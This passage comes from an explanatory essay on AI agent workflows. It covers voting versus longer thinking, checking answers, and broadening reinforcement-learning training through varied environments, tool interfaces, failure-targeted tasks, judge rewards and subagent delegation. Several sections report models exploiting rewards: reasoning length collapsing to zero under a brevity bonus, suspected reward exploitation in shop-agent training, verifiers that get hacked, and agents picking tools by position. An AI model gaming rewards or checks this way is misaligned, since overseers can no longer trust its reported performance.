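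A person can ask what the manager really wanted, which no automatic check can do. But none of these studies measured how many errors human checkers catch, and the experiment with the Boston consultants suggests that people can miss a wrong answer when the argument for it is coherent. Checking everything is also tedious when only 1% of the pieces are wrong. The company could instead send a person the pieces on which votes were split, since the vote count made step 10,241 stand out without anyone reading it. It should add a random sample of the pieces with unanimous votes, because a mistake that every copy makes produces no disagreement.

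### When the check itself is wrong

*K2-Horizon* describes building 9,220 science tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a reference solution and a program that checked answers. One of the most damaging faults, which the paper calls a concordant bug, was that both sometimes contained the same mistake, so the reference solution passed and every correct answer failed. This was the leading cause of tasks that the model wrongly appeared to fail in all four attempts.

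Suppose the task is to find the price before tax of an item that costs $120 with 20% tax. The correct answer is 120 ÷ 1.2, or $100. If someone takes 20% off $120 in both the reference solution and the checking program, both give $96, and the program rejects $100. Letting the agent retry makes this worse, because the agent can pass only by making the same mistake. Adding the tax back to the expected answer reveals the mistake, since $96 plus 20% is $115.20, not $120.

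The developers now require this substitution, and they write the reference solution and the checking program separately. They also submit empty, malformed, truncated, wrong and partly correct answers, all of which must fail. A second model that has seen none of the earlier work then reviews the task.

These probes mainly find checks that are too lenient. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test of agents in a simulated world, adds a way to find checks that are too strict. It takes runs known to be correct, makes some changes that keep them correct and others that make them wrong, and confirms that the verifier gives the right verdict on each. The company could do the same with old reports by reordering the rows of one and changing a total in another. The check should accept the first report, if row order doesn't matter, and reject the second.

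When every attempt fails, the company should examine the check before it blames the agent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model judges to investigate such groups of attempts. The judges look for genuine difficulty, unclear requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure. They also examine whether hidden tests depend on assumptions the task doesn't support. Four identical rejected answers may mean the check is wrong, but in the materials problem all four agents made the same unit conversion and the check was right.

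The overall error rate of a check isn't enough to tell whether its errors are harmless. If a check wrongly rejects a random 5% of correct transactions, the company only has to retry them. Another check might get every credit note wrong, even though it has a lower error rate because it is right about everything else. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites a similar finding from training, where researchers gave an arithmetic verifier systematic errors. The results ranged from slower learning to complete collapse, and the overall error rate didn't predict which would happen.

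### Dividing a fixed budget

A company with a limited budget can pay for more votes, a better check or longer thinking. To choose among them, it could take about 50 pieces with known answers, run the model ten times on each, and look at how the failures are distributed.

- **If an accurate exact test or rule is available**, it should add that first. With a perfect test, the agent needs only one right answer and not a majority, so retries can work even at a 20% success rate, where a vote might well choose a wrong answer.
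- **If most answers to each piece are right and the errors look random**, it should pay for a few more votes.
- **If the same wrong answer keeps winning**, it should try longer thinking on those pieces.
- **If longer thinking doesn't help either**, it should pay for a check that uses new information, such as a different record or a person who knows the supplier.

The table uses invented numbers to show how shared failures can change the best choice. One ordinary answer fails 6% of the time, and each option takes at most about as much work as producing three answers. In the last column, copies share a single outcome 30% of the time, and the reviewing model catches 40% of errors instead of 80%.

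| How the company spends the budget | Failure rate with independent errors | Failure rate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers and a majority vote | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| One answer, a second model's review and one retry | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| One answer with three times as much thinking | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Anchan and Sen prove a more general result about choosing between voting and longer thinking. Voting can't reduce the error rate below a certain floor, because copies sometimes fail together. With the same total budget and enough copies, voting has a lower error rate than longer thinking if that floor is below the error rate that remains after unlimited thinking. In their example, an answer fails 16% of the time at first and 8% of the time with unlimited thinking. Voting does better when the correlation between copies is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

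There is little evidence for applying this rule to real work. Anchan and Sen assumed the benefit of longer thinking without measuring it, and their theorem concerns large numbers of copies, while a company may afford only three or five. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that asking one model five times usually beat automatically designed teams, but they tested this mainly on questions with short, easily matched answers. Two good letters to a supplier will almost never match word for word, so a model would have to judge whether they agree, and it could be wrong. For such work, the company should compare the options on its own pieces at equal cost, counting both the correct work each option rejects and the errors it lets through.

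## Widening the training instead of splitting the task

Splitting a job and checking the pieces don't change the model. If the model can't match payments to invoices at all, or fails whenever a supplier reorganises its tools, the company may do better with a model that has had more training. Anyone who controls the harness can try a split the same day, but training requires graphics processors, practice tasks, a verifier and access to the model's parameters, which for most companies means using an open model.

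Suppose a split adds 50 cents to each job, and training a model that doesn't need the split costs $20,000. The training recovers its cost after 40,000 jobs, if the company is still using the model by then. If a better model comes out after 10,000 jobs and the company switches to it, it has to pay for training again or go back to splitting. Most companies will therefore get broader training by choosing a model whose developer has already done it.

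### More kinds of practice

A developer can widen training by adding more kinds of task. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 environments, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks answers. Some involve sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. In another, the first program generates a mathematical function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the original from the derivative. The environment can therefore check the answer without solving the problem itself.

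Problems that are too easy or too hard give GRPO nothing to learn from, so each environment adjusts its difficulty to the model:

1. The environment has numbered levels. In sorting, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0.
2. The generator picks the level of each new problem at random from the current range.
3. After enough attempts at the highest level in the range, the program calculates the model's accuracy there. If it is at least 90%, the program adds the next level.
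4. Once the range reaches its maximum width, adding a level at the top removes one from the bottom.

With a maximum width of four, a model that masters level 6 moves from levels 3–6 to levels 4–7. Each environment keeps its own range. When the researchers trained models on 256 environments at once, the highest level after 400 steps varied across environments from 0 to 12, so no single setting would have suited them all. Fixed ranges did worse because the model stopped learning from a narrow, easy range once it could solve every problem, and a very wide range wasted most attempts on problems of the wrong difficulty.

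The main test started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it for more than 20,000 hours of processor time, until its scores levelled off. Another 1,100 or so hours of training on the 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised the average by 0.49 points.

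Variety seems to have mattered more than the number of problems. Zeng and colleagues trained copies of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, but every model did better with more environments. This is good evidence that more varied training can raise success on tasks outside the training. But the 50 test environments came from the same collection of puzzles, and the six outside tests also have answers that a program can check, so we can't use these results to predict whether a model will get better at reviewing contracts.

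The researchers wrote all 400 environments by hand. When they tried having language models write them, the models struggled to produce clear problems and reliable checks. A developer can spread that work over many customers, but doing it would rarely make sense for a company with one job to automate.

### One task through many tool interfaces

Training can also keep the task the same and vary the tools, which addresses the failures that Kim and colleagues saw when they regrouped an agent's commands. If a tool always has the same name during training, an agent that recognises the name earns the same reward as one that reads the description. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tried to remove this shortcut in three steps:

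1. They replaced every tool name with a neutral label, so that `forecast(city, date)` became `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. The descriptions stayed the same.
2. They made a second version of each set of tools, with new labels and a new order. It also included an inferior twin of every tool, which was described as slower or out of date, or asked for the wrong inputs.
3. They penalised the model for choosing differently between the two versions.

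The penalty is the KL divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the tools. Here *q* is the probability that the model chooses a tool in the first version, and *p* is the probability that it chooses that tool's counterpart in the second. If the model chooses between two tools with probabilities of 90% and 10% in the first version and 60% and 40% in the second, the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The penalty is zero if the probabilities match. The model still earns reward only for correct calls, so it can't succeed by making the same mistake in both versions.

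The researchers tested two small Qwen models on 2,501 requests, with 13 kinds of change absent from training. Some added typing errors or lookalike tools. Others added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the familiar tool, which made the familiar one the wrong choice. The researchers sorted the changes into three groups. The table shows the percentage of correct calls, and "changed" is the average over those groups.

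| Version of the model | 3B, original | 3B, changed | 4B, original | 4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| GRPO with one interface | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| The same, with neutral names in the test | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| GRPO with varied interfaces | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Varied interfaces and the penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

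The full method beat ordinary GRPO on changed tools by 15.5 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. The consistency penalty contributed only 1.9 and 1.0 points of those gains. Hiding the names accounted for most of the rest in the smaller model, but it hurt the larger one until that model had trained on varied interfaces. Because each version was trained only once, the benefit of variety is much better established than that of the penalty.

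The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested the smaller model on requests for the cheaper or faster tool. The full method scored 53.6%, compared with 51.7% without the penalty and 48.1% without the twins. When a single near-duplicate tool replaced both the twins and the shuffling, accuracy fell to 43.7%, below the 46.0% of the model trained on one interface. This poorly designed variation had taught the agent a new shortcut, which was to choose by position. The agent was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came first, but only 16.5% when the more expensive one did.

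The trained agents also depended on software that translated tool names into neutral labels during use. In one experiment, renaming the actions "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut an older shopping agent's score from 78.9 to 5.5. After consistency training, it scored 76.0 with the new names, but swapping "search" and "click" still reduced its score to zero. Tajdini and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model on longer customer-service conversations. Consistency training gave the smallest drop when the tools changed, but ordinary GRPO scored higher before and after the change, so GRPO would be the better choice there.

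### Practice built from an agent's own failures

Neither method uses a particular agent's mistakes to choose its training tasks. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that handled orders for a simulated shop. At regular intervals, a language model reads a sample of failed and successful attempts and describes the recurring mistakes. Another language model then creates up to ten new tasks that target them. For instance, if the agent keeps picking the wrong version of a product, the new tasks involve items that differ only in size or colour.

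The task generator first carries out a valid sequence of tool calls in the simulated shop, then writes a customer request to match. Starting from known correct actions avoids tasks with no valid solution. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on a separate set of shop tasks.

| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after imitation of worked examples |
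|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on general shop tasks | 69.0 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning that adds tasks built from failures | 74.9 | 78.1 |

The stronger starting model got worse with more training on general tasks but improved when the tasks targeted its mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that general training may have led the model to repeat tool calls or exploit the reward. The early targeted tasks mostly concerned missing actions, and later ones concerned subtler mistakes, such as failing to ask the customer for confirmation.

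The tools and the shop's policies were the same in training and testing, so the gains show only that the agent got better at this job. The researchers didn't test whether it got worse at anything else. When training started from the original model, targeted practice raised the chance of succeeding at a task three times in a row from 43.2% to 51.2%, so the shop would still need to check refunds. The experiments used 64 graphics processors and a separate 235-billion-parameter model to play the customers.

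This method can't target a failure that never appears during practice. If credit notes are rare, a company should add them deliberately instead of waiting for the agent to get one wrong. Even a company that can't train a model can group its agent's failures this way, then use the groups to decide which pieces need a check.

### When a judge supplies the reward

Widening training to open-ended answers means rewarding the model by judgement. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) show in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* how this can improve some abilities and damage others. Their employer, Gnani.AI, adapted a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for English and eight Indian languages.

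The first round of reinforcement learning, which didn't use a judge, rewarded mathematics, multiple-choice answers, correct formatting and office tool use, but not answering in the right language. On a set of questions about passages in Indian languages, the share the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An experimental version with a language reward did much better on those questions. It needed some English practice too, because rewarding only Indian scripts had taught the model to use them for English questions. This version also learned to make one tool call at a time, and its score on a test that required two at once fell from 69.5% to 0.5%.

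Raj and colleagues then trained this version further, using another model as a judge to compare its answers. Scores rose by 13.2 points on a programming test, 8.8 on an exam-style test of knowledge, and 4.4 on a test of following instructions in Indian languages. None of these tests directly measures the quality of open-ended answers, which was the reason for using a judge. The judge also learned from another model's preferences, and they haven't checked it against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

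On questions whose answer is a short phrase from a passage, scores fell by 24 to 38 points. The model usually still found the answer but put it in a sentence. If the expected answer is "1947" and the model writes "It became independent in 1947", the response contains all of the expected answer, but only one of its five words matches. The score combines these two fractions, 1 and 0.2, as 2 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2), which gives 0.33 instead of 1. A person may prefer the sentence, but software that needs a date may not accept it.

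The loss in translation was more serious. When the model was asked to translate into English, the share of its output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often copied the original text. The judge had rewarded better answers in general without protecting the model's ability to translate.

Attempts to correct side effects caused new ones. The judge compared only the final answers, so the length of the model's reasoning drifted. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. They eventually penalized only reasoning above a generous length limit. Mixing verifiable tasks back in also failed. The researchers intended these tasks to make up 30% of the training, but the actual share was about 20%, because many groups of attempts had all passed or all failed and were useless to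 GRPO.

The most successful repair trained the model to match its word probabilities from before it was trained with the judge. This recovered 81% of the loss across the six tests where scores had fallen and kept about three quarters of the programming gain, but it lowered the score on school mathematics in Indian languages by 4.8 points. Anyone who trains a model to fix one weakness should also retest what it already did well, including simple requirements such as the language and format of the answer.

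### Training a model to divide its own work

A model can also learn when to delegate. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one agent creates subagents during the job, gives them separate subtasks that can run at the same time, and combines their results. The best-documented commercial example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 can direct up to 300 through 4,000 steps. These figures describe only scale, and the survey notes that the published details aren't enough to reproduce the training or its ablations, so the figures don't establish an advantage at equal compute.

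Moonshot trained K2.5's main agent while keeping its subagents fixed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, instead trained one model to play both roles. Their method, LEAD-RL, addresses a problem with rewarding a whole team for the final answer. A subagent may send a misleading report that the main agent ignores, or a useful one that it misinterprets. During training, a judge labels each report, and the label limits how much of the team's advantage, *A*, the subagent inherits:

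- A helpful report gets max(*A*, 0), so a failed team doesn't discourage it.
- A harmful report gets min(*A*, 0), so a successful team doesn't reinforce it.
- A neutral report gets *A*.

They tested the method on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-3-Flash before training | 59.0 | 58.0 |
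| Ling-3-Flash after training | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4 | 75.3 |

Ling-3-Flash gained nothing from subagents before training, but seven points afterwards. The runs with and without subagents had the same budget limit, but Wu and colleagues give token counts only for those with subagents. A single agent may have stopped well before the limit, so the gain might not hold if both used the same amount of compute. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. A version trained only to imitate examples already scored 72.5% with subagents, and LEAD-RL raised this by one point. Training only the main agent lowered the score to 70.4%.

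The reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on the number of steps that had to happen in sequence. Suppose the main agent takes ten steps and sends out three subagents, which work in parallel and take 20, 30 and 40. The total is 100 steps, but the longest sequence is only 10 + 40 = 50. LEAD-RL cut the average length of this sequence from 403 steps after imitation to 244, only slightly below the original model's 251. This should make the answers arrive sooner, but it doesn't make them cheaper if the subagents still do a lot of work in parallel.

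Even very capable models may delegate badly. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had coding agents improve the software that runs a language model and expressed the result as income per hour of processor time. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used subagents when they were optional. When subagents were required, with the same budget, Opus's result rose from $7.31 to $10.32, but Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Sol had rebuilt the software when it worked alone, but it gave its subagents 18 small adjustments to the existing design. These are single comparisons, but Sol's result shows how splitting a task can rule out the best approach before the work begins.

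A model can also manage a long job without delegating. *Mosaic* (2026) contrasts subagents with compaction, which rewrites the main agent's context in a shorter form. Other models learn to summarize earlier steps as they work. On BrowseComp, a 35-billion-parameter model trained with LEAD-RL scored 70.0%, while MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of similar size that manages its own context, scored 67.9%. The test conditions differed, so the small gap doesn't show that delegation is better.

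### Is splitting by hand a stopgap?

Companies may soon no longer need to split long jobs by hand if longer and broader training teaches models to manage them. Stronger models have already gained less from teams of agents on some tasks, and Yuan and colleagues, who developed SAIGE, found that tightly connected work often suits a single agent better. Developers can also use a job's subtasks in training without building them into the harness. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide the reward among an attempt's subtasks, so that good work on one part earns credit even if another part goes wrong.

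The opposing view is that splitting has benefits that training won't replace, such as avoiding the limits of long contexts. NVIDIA's model, as adapted by Raj and colleagues, had trained directly on texts of about 131,000 tokens, yet its score for retrieving exact information fell from 95.9 with 8,000 tokens to 14.0 with 128,000. Later training then raised its average recall score from 57.1 to 84.0. A long context window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use everything in it, but training can reduce the problem.

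The cost of rereading a long history, which Anchan and Sen saw in their ledger experiment, is harder to eliminate through training. Cheaper computing or better compaction would reduce it, but a company running thousands of jobs may still find short contexts worthwhile.

Better models weaken the case for splitting work among agents much more than the case for independent checks, which seem likely to stay useful the longest. No amount of training lets a model confirm a delivery date that appears only in a supplier's records. These checks don't require several agents, since one agent could do all the work and stop after each transaction while a program compares it with the bank statement.

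To find out whether training is making a particular split unnecessary, the company could keep a set of past jobs of several lengths and rerun them each time it changes models. It could run each job with one agent, with the company's split and with the model's choice of subagents, all at the same total cost. If the company's split stops helping on 40 transactions but still helps on 200, the new model has raised the crossover point, and the company can drop the split for ordinary accounts and keep it for the largest ones.
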